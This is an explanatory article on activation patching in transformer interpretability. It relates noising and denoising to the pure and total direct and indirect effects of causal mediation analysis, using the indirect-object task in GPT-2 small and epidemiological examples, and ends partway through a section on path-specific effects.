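# Pure and Total Natural Direct and Indirect Effects in Activation Patching

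## Activation patching and the four model runs behind it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores the internal values, or activations, of one part. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and overwrites that part's activations with the stored ones. The resulting change in the output measures the part's effect. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among its other names.

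The last of these names comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect on people passes through some intermediate variable. Their notation fits a patched network well, and it shows that there are two possible patches for any one component and pair of inputs, a choice that is easy to overlook.

### What a transformer computes

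Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. It then maintains a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

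Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) add to the stream at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from their streams, and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the current position's stream. An MLP works on each position separately. Each layer has several heads that operate in parallel, followed by one MLP. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the examples below, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

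If x is the stream that enters a layer of GPT-2 small, the layer computes

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

and then

x_next = z + MLP(z).

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write the layer this way in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and count the normalisation step before each head or MLP as part of that component. Both lines only add to the stream, so x passes straight through the first line and z through the second, whatever the heads and the MLP do.

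This means that no component is the only path from input to output. The paths around a component make up its bypass, which also carries information about the input. A head's bypass consists of the unchanged stream x and the other eleven heads in its layer, and an MLP's bypass is z. In models that apply a layer's heads and MLP in parallel to the same input, such as the Pythia family, each head's bypass also includes the MLP.

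### The indirect object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and the two occurrences of his name are labelled S1 and S2. A model can solve the task by collecting the names so far, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they grouped by function. Their result has become the most common test case for methods for locating behaviours in a network.

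The usual single-number measure of the output for IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, with the indirect object ahead of the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction also cancels the effect of any component that merely raises the logits of all names equally because the sentence calls for a name.

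The main alternative to the logit difference is probability. GPT-2 small assigns the indirect object a probability of 49% on average. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and recommended the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

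Patching needs a second input, and the choice of that input determines what the experiment can find. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt is a similar prompt, usually a well-formed sentence, that removes the behaviour or changes the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of prompts with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation identifies components that represent the language. Patching cannot detect a component that has the same activation on both prompts, however much the model's output depends on it, because overwriting a value with itself changes nothing.

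One of the two standard corruptions for IOI swaps the roles of the names. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Neel Nanda's essay *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses the same swap in its worked example. Only the identity of the repeated name changes, so the corrupted sentence is still a valid IOI sentence, with "John" as its answer. If the metric remains Mary minus John, its average on the corrupted prompts should lie near −3.56.

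The other corruption replaces all the names with unrelated ones, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call the distribution of such sentences pABC. The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice and the sentence has no single plausible answer. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears, and since the generator draws names at random, the logit difference between them should average about zero. This corruption is more drastic than a swap because it removes the repeated name, which a swap keeps, and so leaves heads that detect repetition with nothing to detect.

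Wang and colleagues often used pABC differently, overwriting activations with their average over many such sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead match each clean prompt with one pABC prompt built from the same template. They point out that no input produces the average activation, and the definitions below need an actual second input. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other. Wang and colleagues ensured this by using only names, places and objects that are one token long.

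An older way to corrupt the prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and swapping names identify different heads as important on IOI. They recommend swapping because they suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it normally receives.

### Reading a nested counterfactual

Mediation analysis works with a treatment, a baseline, a mediator and an outcome. In a patching experiment, the treatment is the clean input, a, and the baseline is the corrupted input, a'. The mediator M is the component under study, with activation M(a) on the clean input and M(a') on the corrupted one. The outcome Y is the logit difference, and Y(a) and Y(a') are its values in the two unpatched runs.

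The key notation, Y(a, M(a')), is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another, and is easiest to read from the inside out. M(a') is the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. Y(a, M(a')) is the model's logit difference on the clean prompt when the component's activation is set to M(a').

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain the same expression, Y(a, M(a')), with a trial in which some unemployed people attended job-search workshops and others received only a booklet. The outcome was depression, and one possible mediator was finding work. Y(a, M(a')) is the symptoms a person would have after attending the workshops if their employment status were what it would have been with the booklet alone.

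Nobody can observe that quantity in a person, because it combines two conditions that exclude each other. Statisticians therefore call it a cross-world outcome. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) illustrates the difficulty with a drug trial in which the mediator is how much aspirin patients take. To hold a patient's aspirin at the level they would take under the other condition, an experimenter would have to test the same patient under both conditions, which is rarely feasible. Steen and Vansteelandt conclude that these analyses always rest on assumptions that no study design can verify.

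Unlike a human subject, a neural network has no memory of its previous run, so a researcher can run it on a', record the activation, and then run it on a with the recorded activation inserted. This measures the cross-world outcome directly.

### Four outputs from one component

The component can have its clean or its corrupted activation, and the rest of the model can run on the clean or the corrupted input, which makes four combinations. For any treatment with two levels, Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise gives four nested outcomes, two of which are cross-world. The other two are the same as the unpatched runs, because giving a component the activation it would have had anyway changes nothing. Y(a, M(a)) therefore equals Y(a), and Y(a', M(a')) equals Y(a').

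Let h be the component's output on the clean prompt, and let r be everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by bypassing the component. Let h' and r' be the same quantities for the corrupted prompt. The layer equations show that the later layers receive r + h in the clean run and r' + h' in the corrupted run. In the two patched runs, they receive r' + h and r + h', and there may be no single prompt that produces either sum.

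Here are the four outputs for an invented attention head, with numbers of roughly the size that IOI gives under pABC:

| | Head has its clean activation | Head has its corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Y(a) = 4 | Y(a, M(a')) = 1.5 |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | Y(a', M(a)) = 1 | Y(a') = 0 |

All components share the two unpatched runs, and each component also needs two patched runs. Filling in this table for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 290 runs per pair of prompts. Researchers then average over many pairs (Vaidvanathan and colleagues use 1,000), but a single pair is enough to produce the four outputs.

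### Two ways to patch

Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the component's activation, M(a).
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output, Y(a').
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the component, replace its output with M(a), and let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
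4. Record the new output, Y(a', M(a)), and compare it with Y(a').

In noising, the reverse of denoising, the researcher stores M(a') from the corrupted run, inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, and compares the result, Y(a, M(a')), with Y(a). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising shows which patches restore the behaviour, and noising shows which patches break it.

In both procedures the layers before the component stay as they were, while everything after it responds to the patch. If a later head takes its input from the patched one, the later head's output changes too, and that change counts towards the result. (Path patching, a finer technique that Wang and colleagues introduced, can hold later heads fixed in order to isolate a single route. Plain activation patching leaves them free.)

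Both operations are called activation patching, and authors differ on which one they mean. Zhang and Nanda define the technique as three runs: clean, corrupted, and corrupted with a clean activation restored. This is denoising, which doesn't use the fourth output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring how important a component is. Two papers can therefore report patching effects for the same head on the same prompts that come from comparing different runs.

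The two procedures give different results for the head in the table, so the choice between them matters. The logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John", and 0 on the corrupted prompt, which makes the two names equally probable. Denoising the head raises the logit difference from 0 to 1, restoring 25% of the full gap of 4. Noising the head lowers it from 4 to 1.5, removing 62.5% of the gap.

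Both patches swap the same two activations of the same head, yet one changes the output by 1 and the other by 2.5. Measurement error cannot explain this gap, because all four numbers are exact outputs of the same fixed network. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions "are not just symmetric mirrors of each other" and consider the point underrated.

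## Pure and total effects as Robins and Greenland defined them

The two patching results for the invented head, 1 and 2.5, match two quantities that epidemiologists defined for studying people. An exposure such as smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure and partly by other routes, and a doctor may want to know how much of the harm passes through blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, addressed the general problem of separating an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable.

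Researchers commonly estimated the exposure's effect twice, once with a statistical adjustment for the intermediate and once without. If the adjustment shrank the estimate a lot, they concluded that most of the effect ran through the intermediate. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) cites a study of education and breast cancer after menopause. More educated women had a higher risk, but adjusting for reproductive factors such as childlessness reduced the difference, and the researchers concluded that known risk factors largely explained it.

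Robins and Greenland showed that this method can be biased. One reason is that a third factor may affect both the intermediate and the outcome (confounding). Kaufman and colleagues then constructed two artificial populations with no confounding. The method was still unreliable unless they also ruled out interaction, meaning that for some people the effect of the exposure depends on the intermediate.

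Interaction also makes the original question ambiguous. If blood pressure does more damage in smokers than in nonsmokers, then "the effect of blood pressure" on the same person differs depending on whether that person smokes. Robins and Greenland give the two effects separate names.

### The four definitions

In the notation for patching, with the values of the invented head from the previous section, the definitions are:

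| Effect | Definition | What changes | What stays fixed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | The input to the rest of the model | The component, at its corrupted value | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | The input to the rest of the model | The component, at its clean value | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | The component | The rest of the model, on the corrupted input | 1 − 0 = 1 |
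| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | The component | The rest of the model, on the clean input | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |

For smoking, the PDE is the change in a nonsmoker's risk if they took up smoking but their blood pressure stayed the same. The TDE is the effect of smoking with blood pressure fixed at the level the person would have as a smoker. The PIE is the effect of giving a nonsmoker the blood pressure they would have as a smoker, without the smoking. The TIE is how much the rise in blood pressure from smoking adds to a smoker's risk.

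Each row compares two outcomes that differ in only one respect, assuming that Y(a) equals Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a') equals Y(a', M(a')). *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) lists this as the composition assumption.

### What "pure" and "total" refer to

If the component and its bypass contributed independently to the output, swapping the component's activation would have the same effect on either prompt, so the PIE would equal the TIE and the PDE would equal the TDE. For the invented head, the clean activation alone adds 1 to the corrupted run, a clean bypass alone adds 1.5, and both together add 4. The extra 1.5 comes from their interaction, which total effects include and pure effects leave out.

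An equation that Steen and Vansteelandt use makes the bookkeeping explicit. Let i be 1 if the rest of the model runs on the clean input and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and let j be 1 or 0 in the same way for the component's activation. Then

Y = β₀ + β₁i + β₂j + β₃ij.

The four outcomes determine the four coefficients exactly, giving β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 1.5. The PDE is β₁ and the PIE is β₂. The TDE is β₁ + β₃ and the TIE is β₂ + β₃, so only the total effects include the interaction coefficient β₃.

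The terms "total" and "pure" are easy to misread. A "total" indirect effect is still only an indirect effect and differs from the total effect, TE = Y(a) − Y(a'). A "pure" indirect effect describes what the component does while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt, so it isn't the component's contribution in isolation.

One direct and one indirect effect add up to TE as long as exactly one of them is total. To prove this, subtract and add the cross-world outcome Y(a, M(a')):

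TE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] = TIE + PDE.

Doing the same with the other cross-world outcome, Y(a', M(a)), gives

TE = [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))] + [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] = TDE + PIE.

For the invented head, these are 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and 3 + 1 = 4. The two pure effects add up to only 2.5, because neither includes the interaction, and the two total effects add up to 5.5, because both do. (A finer decomposition reports the interaction as a term of its own.)

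The two sums correspond to two orders in which to turn the corrupted run into the clean one. If the bypass changes first, the logit difference rises from 0 to 1.5 (the PDE), and changing the component then raises it from 1.5 to 4 (the TIE). If the component changes first, the logit difference rises from 0 to 1 (the PIE), and changing the bypass then raises it from 1 to 4 (the TDE). In both orders, the effect of the last change includes the interaction. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either order.

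The identities hold for every pair of prompts and therefore for averages over many pairs. They can also be written with ratios, in which case the effects multiply instead of adding. For the invented head, the PDE multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by about 4.5 and the TIE multiplies them by about 12.2. The other decomposition gives factors of about 2.7 and 20.1, and the product is about 55 in both cases.

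This matters most when someone asks for a percentage. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses the PDE divided by TE as the fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks that runs through a pathway that does not involve hypertension. For the invented head, that ratio is 37.5%. The TDE divided by TE is an equally legitimate measure of the fraction, and gives 75%.

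### One abbreviation, two effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl replaced "pure" with "natural" because the mediator keeps the value it would naturally have rather than one an experimenter sets. His natural direct effect (NDE) is the PDE, and his natural indirect effect (NIE) is the PIE. Since both are pure effects, they do not generally add up to TE. Pearl's theorem relating them to TE also uses the reversed comparison.

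Much of the later literature kept Pearl's name for the direct effect but used NIE for the total indirect effect (TIE), which does add to the direct effect to give the total effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* gives Pearl's definition of the NIE, then adopts the TIE definition as the common usage. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) also uses NIE for the TIE, and mentions the TDE and PIE as an alternative pair. The glossary in *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* uses the TIE definition too, defining the NIE "when the exposure is present".

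Pearl's direct effect matches Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect, but his formula for the indirect effect holds the treatment at its baseline, which makes it their pure indirect effect. Steen and Vansteelandt write that Pearl adopted the same definitions as the pure direct and total indirect effects, which is right only for the direct effect.

In interpretability, Vaidvanathan and colleagues say in a footnote that they follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who uses NIE for the total indirect effect and PIE for Pearl's quantity. They chose this convention because noising is more common.

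Other papers mark the distinction in the effect's name. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* adds a subscript for the level at which the other factor stays fixed, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* adds a P for pure or a T for total.

| Source | PDE | TDE | PIE | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | Pure direct | Total direct | Pure indirect | Total indirect |
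| Pearl | NDE | – | NIE | – |
| *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* | NDE | Total direct | Pure indirect | NIE |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, after VanderWeele | PDE | – | PIE | NIE |
| *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* | NDE₀ | – | – | NIE₁ |
| *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* | PNDE | TNDE | PNIE | TNIE |

"This head's NIE is a quarter of the total effect" is true of the invented head if NIE has Pearl's meaning, but under VanderWeele's meaning the correct figure is 62.5%. "The NDE and the NIE add up to the total effect" is true by construction under VanderWeele's convention, but under Pearl's it is false for any component that interacts with its bypass. "This head has an NIE of zero" can mean either that restoring the head in a corrupted run has no effect or that corrupting it in a clean run has no effect, and either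 can be true without the other.

### Why trials cannot separate the effects

Each of the four effects contains a cross-world outcome, which nobody can observe in a person. A crossover trial comes closest, because each participant goes through both conditions in turn. But Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial that randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

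The reason is visible in a classification that Kaufman and colleagues use, which sorts people by how they would respond to each combination of exposure and intermediate. Take four people in whom the intermediate occurs if and only if they are exposed, and in whom the outcome also occurs if and only if they are exposed. They differ only in what brings the outcome about:

| The outcome occurs if the person has | PDE | TDE | PIE | TIE |
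|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exposure, with or without the intermediate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The intermediate, with or without the exposure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least one of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A crossover trial would record the same data for all four people, with the intermediate and the outcome both present under exposure and both absent without it. Pearl describes a patient like the one in the third row, who takes aspirin only when treated and responds to the treatment only with aspirin. The treatment works for this patient but has no natural direct effect.

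Suppose the trial could also randomise the intermediate, for instance by giving some participants a drug that keeps their blood pressure low. Robins and Greenland found that such a trial separates the effects if and only if exposure and intermediate never interact.

In an invented population, everyone who smokes develops high blood pressure, and half of all people would develop it even if they didn't smoke. Smokers with high blood pressure always have a heart attack, and half of smokers still have one if doctors keep their blood pressure low. Nonsmokers never have a heart attack, whatever their blood pressure.

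The PDE requires the average outcome if everyone smoked but kept their nonsmoking blood pressure. The half who have high pressure even as nonsmokers would all have heart attacks. The PDE is 1 if the other half are exactly the people who would have a heart attack as smokers with low pressure, and 0.5 if they are exactly the people who would not. Each arm of the trial would give the same results in both cases, because researchers cannot observe what blood pressure a participant who smokes with drug-lowered pressure would have had as a nonsmoker.

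The trial does show that keeping blood pressure low in every smoker would prevent half of the heart attacks, whichever case holds. Robins and Greenland pointed out that researchers can still estimate this preventable fraction when the exposure and the intermediate interact.

### Cross-world independence

To obtain a single value for the PDE, Pearl assumed that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a') for every value m. In the example, this means that the blood pressure a person would have as a nonsmoker carries no information about whether they would have a heart attack as a smoker with pressure m. The two variables belong to incompatible conditions, hence the name cross-world independence. (A weaker form requires it only among people with the same background characteristics.) Under this assumption,

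E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a') = m).

The derivation splits the population by the value of M(a'). The average outcome within each group is E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m], which independence reduces to E[Y(a, m)]. A trial can measure all the remaining terms. In the invented population, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, halfway between the two possibilities. The trial data are equally compatible with 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the choice of 0.75 rests entirely on the independence assumption.

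Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, object to this. They compare Pearl's causal model with a weaker one due to Robins, which assumes independence only among variables in the same hypothetical condition. For a given causal diagram, the two models make the same predictions about every experiment on the exposure, intermediate and outcome, but only Pearl's yields a value for the PDE. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which that value is wrong although all the experimental predictions are right, so no intervention on the diagram's variables could reveal the error.

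They do not conclude that the PDE is meaningless. Under the weaker model, they derive upper and lower bounds for it, which can be informative. They also take seriously a reply from Pearl about nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a nonsmoker's blood pressure but all the other harms of smoking, which is the outcome needed for the PDE.

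Robins and Richardson respond that the story adds variables to the diagram. Smoking now has two parts, nicotine and everything else, and an experimenter can give people one without the other. The PDE becomes the effect of a possible intervention, and a trial of the new cigarettes could refute an earlier estimate of it. Their argument therefore allows the PDE wherever someone can describe such a split and defend the claim that each part acts only along its own route, which is hard to do for many exposures.

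### Running the network again

Robins and Richardson also describe an experiment that would measure the PDE directly. The experimenter would withhold the exposure, record the intermediate, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", and then apply the exposure with the intermediate set to the recorded value. They remark that returning subjects to that state is usually impossible, for instance if the outcome is death.

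In a network, this procedure is ordinary patching. The patched run serves the same purpose as the nicotine-free cigarette, since the clean prompt acts on everything except the patched component. The researcher can average the cross-world outcomes over many pairs of prompts without making any independence assumptions. The remaining statistical question is whether the sampled prompts represent the ones of interest.

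In medicine, the data sometimes determine which version of a natural effect researchers can report. Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021) observe in *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis* that researchers may be able to plausibly identify only one version, and advise them to state openly which one they report. Someone patching a network can compute both versions with one more run, so they have to choose between them based on the question they want to answer.

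### The recanting witness

One more obstacle from the medical literature has entered the discussion of transformers. Suppose the exposure affects a variable L, and L affects the outcome both through the mediator and by a route around it. Smoking might change how much people exercise, for example, and exercise affects the heart both through blood pressure and in other ways. Written out in full, the cross-world outcome is then

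Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a'))).

The same person's L has to take its exposed value on one route and its unexposed value on the other. Causal theorists call L a recanting witness, after someone who changes their testimony. The standard source is *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), which derived graphical conditions under which experiments can identify the effect along chosen paths. For natural direct and indirect effects, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the condition that the treatment causes no confounder of the mediator and outcome.

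With a recanting witness, even Pearl's stronger model no longer yields a value for the PDE, because the PDE depends on how L(a) and L(a') are related within the same person. Robins and Richardson show that a value can be obtained by further assuming either that L(a) and L(a') are independent or that one is a fixed function of the other. These two assumptions lead to different formulas, and we can't tell from data on these variables which one holds.

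Some effects remain identifiable despite a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides a total effect among the four paths that exist when there is both a witness L and a mediator. The data cannot generally identify the separate effects of the two paths through L, but the paper's formulas imply that their sum is still identifiable.

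Vaidvanathan and colleagues claim that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every component of a transformer. The claim is correct about the structure, because the stream x both feeds each attention head and bypasses it, as z does for an MLP. Even without the skip connection, the other heads in the layer would carry information from x around the patched head, since they also take x as input.

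Recorded, unpatched runs would be inadequate for estimating these effects even if the dependence between L(a) and L(a') were known. The head's output is a fixed function of x, so the records never combine a clean stream with a corrupted head output. This violates a condition that Benkeser and colleagues list, which is that any value the mediator takes under one treatment must also be possible under the other.

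Direct computation avoids both difficulties. For a given pair of prompts, x(a) and x(a') are known vectors, and the patched run uses each where the definition requires it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues themselves compute the PIE, TIE and PDE this way, from four runs.

They also suspect, because of the witness, that the TIE fails to isolate a component's own contribution. The suspicion may be justified, but the witness is weak evidence for it, because whether pure and total effects differ depends on interaction. Suppose x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a head outputs 2x, and the logit difference is the sum x + 2x. Here x is a recanting witness, yet the PIE and the TIE are both 2. Now suppose the input is 1 or 0, the mediator copies it, and the outcome is the product of the two. This system has no recanting witness, but the PIE is 0 and the TIE is 1.

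## Pearl's identity and the reversed comparison

In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, Pearl (2014) recalls that researchers neglected pure and total effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland showed that ordinary trials cannot measure them. In a 2001 paper, Pearl revived them as "natural" effects and proved an identity linking them to the total effect. The identity uses the same two conditions twice, the second time with baseline and treatment exchanged. In patching, this exchange only requires relabelling the two prompts, but it turns total direct and indirect effects into pure ones.

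### The patient who takes aspirin only when treated

Pearl's main example is a drug trial in which the drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin to treat them. The aspirin is the mediator, and it may also affect the disease or change how well the drug works.

The drug's controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), compares the drug with no drug when every patient takes the same dose of aspirin, m. The natural direct effect, NDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), makes the same comparison with each patient taking the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug.

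A manufacturer who wants to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural direct effect. Patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so no single dose m represents them all.

For the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the experimenter withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. This effect has no controlled version because no variable can be fixed to block the direct path, whereas fixing the aspirin dose blocks the path through aspirin.

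The patient discussed earlier takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps only when taken with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing and recovery counts as 1, TE is 1 but both natural effects are 0. The controlled direct effect is 0 with no aspirin and 1 with a sufficient dose of it.

The result is different if the comparison starts from the treated patient, who is well and taking both medicines. Withdrawing only the drug changes recovery by −1, and so does withdrawing only the aspirin. These are the natural direct and indirect effects of going from treatment to no treatment.

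### Theorem 3 and its proof

Write a'→a for a comparison that starts from a' and changes to a, and a→a' for its reverse. Exchanging a and a' in the two definitions gives

NDE(a→a') = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a)

NIE(a→a') = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a).

Theorem 3 in Pearl's 2001 paper has two forms:

TE = NDE(a'→a) − NIE(a→a')

TE = NIE(a'→a) − NDE(a→a').

To prove the first, write out both terms and cancel Y(a, M(a')):

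[Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a)] = Y(a) − Y(a').

In the second form, the other cross-world outcome cancels:

[Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a)] = Y(a) − Y(a').

The proof needs no assumption about the model's shape. For the aspirin patient, both forms give 0 − (−1) = 1. For the invented attention head, with outputs of 4, 1.5, 1 and 0, the first form gives 1.5 − (1.5 − 4) = 4 and the second gives 1 − (1 − 4) = 4.

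The minus sign is there because the reversed effect measures a step in the opposite direction. Between the corrupted output of 0 and the clean output of 4 lies the mixed output of 1.5. The NDE covers the distance from 0 up to 1.5. The reversed NIE covers the rest from the other end, going from 4 down to 1.5, which is −2.5. Subtracting it counts that stretch as a rise of 2.5, the same as the total indirect effect (TIE). In general,

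TIE = −NIE(a→a') and TDE = −NDE(a→a').

Theorem 3 therefore contains Robins and Greenland's two decompositions, TIE + PDE and TDE + PIE, but expressed using only pure effects.

Pearl concedes that the identity looks strange, but he shows that it reduces to the familiar sum in linear models. Suppose the treatment t changes from 0 to 1, the mediator is m = αt and the outcome is y = βt + γm. The NDE is β and the NIE is αγ. Each effect is proportional to the change in t, so changing t from 1 to 0 gives −β and −αγ. Subtracting a reversed effect is therefore the same as adding the forward one, so TE = NDE + NIE = β + αγ.

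Linearity is sufficient for the sum to hold, but not necessary. The sum holds whenever reversing the comparison only flips the sign of the indirect effect, that is, when PIE = TIE. For example, the output r³ + h³, where r comes from the bypass and h from the component, is nonlinear in both, but the sum still holds because a given change in h has the same effect at every value of r.

### Two shares of one improvement

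Pearl's 2014 article applies the definitions to an invented educational program that encourages students to do homework. With the program, 75% of students do the homework, compared with 40% without it. The exam success rates are 80% with both program and homework, 40% with the program alone, 30% with homework alone and 20% with neither. Pearl assumes a randomised trial with no confounding between homework and success, which makes it possible to compute the average cross-world outcomes:

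| | Homework at its rate with the program | Homework at its rate without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 70% | 56% |
| No program | 27.5% | 24% |

The total effect is 46 percentage points, the NDE is 32 and the NIE is 3.5. The difference TE − NDE is 14 points, or 30.4% of the total. Pearl describes this as the part of the effect owed to mediation, because it would disappear if homework stopped responding to the program. The NIE, less than 8% of the total, is the part that mediation alone explains.

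A school that already runs the program would lose 14 points if the program no longer increased homework. A school without the program would gain 3.5 points if it raised homework by other means to the level the program would produce. Both numbers are natural indirect effects in Pearl's sense, each measured from the school's present situation.

In a footnote, Pearl objects to authors who define the NIE as TE − NDE, which makes it the TIE. He complains that such a quantity is redundant, but this objection is weak for a neural network, where noising measures the TIE without first computing the NDE. He also complains that the direct and indirect effects then no longer refer to the same change, which makes them hard to compare. For the invented head, the PDE of 1.5 and the PIE of 1 both start from the corrupted run, whereas the TIE of 2.5 starts from a run whose bypass is already clean. Comparing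 the two pure effects is fairer in this respect, but their sum is 1.5 less than the total effect.

### Calling the clean prompt the baseline

Nothing in the definitions requires the baseline to be the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt takes that role, the same four runs of the invented head give:

| Effect | Corrupted prompt as baseline | Clean prompt as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 4 | −4 |
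| PDE | 1.5 | −3 |
| TDE | 3 | −1.5 |
| PIE | 1 | −2.5 |
| TIE | 2.5 | −1 |

Reversing the comparison flips every sign, because each change is now measured from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. It also swaps each pure effect with the corresponding total effect. The noising patch lowers the output from 4 to 1.5, so the pure indirect effect of the reversed comparison is −2.5. The noising effect is the negative of this pure effect when it is reported as a positive drop of 2.5.

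The mediated interaction (INT), which is TIE minus PIE, doesn't change when the comparison is reversed. It is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 with the corrupted baseline and −1 − (−2.5) = 1.5 with the clean one. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' formula, INT is the product of the change in the component, the change in the bypass and an average curvature of the later layers between the four runs. Reversal flips the sign of both changes but keeps the same four runs, so the product doesn't change.

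The baseline does change whether the interaction amplifies or shrinks the indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues read a positive INT as a sign that the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect. This holds with the corrupted baseline, where an INT of 1.5 raises the indirect effect from 1 to 2.5. With the clean baseline, the same INT shrinks the indirect effect from −2.5 to −1.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) uses the labels 0 and 1 in place of "pure" and "total", which makes this dependence easier to see. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* assigns each effect a level, the number of its fixed arguments that have the treated value. With two mediators, each effect has three fixed arguments, so exchanging the conditions would turn a level-0 effect into a level-3 effect and a level-1 effect into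 a level-2 effect.

### Does only denoising isolate the component?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that denoising measures the PIE, the effect that flows exclusively through the component, while noising measures the PIE plus INT, the component's interaction with its bypass. If they are right, denoising is the better measure of what a component itself contributes.

The proof relies on path-specific effects, which Pearl's 2001 paper defines in general form. The effect along chosen paths is the change in the output when each variable in the model responds to the new input along those paths and receives values from a reference condition, x*, along all others. Pearl's definition includes the words "relative to reference x*".

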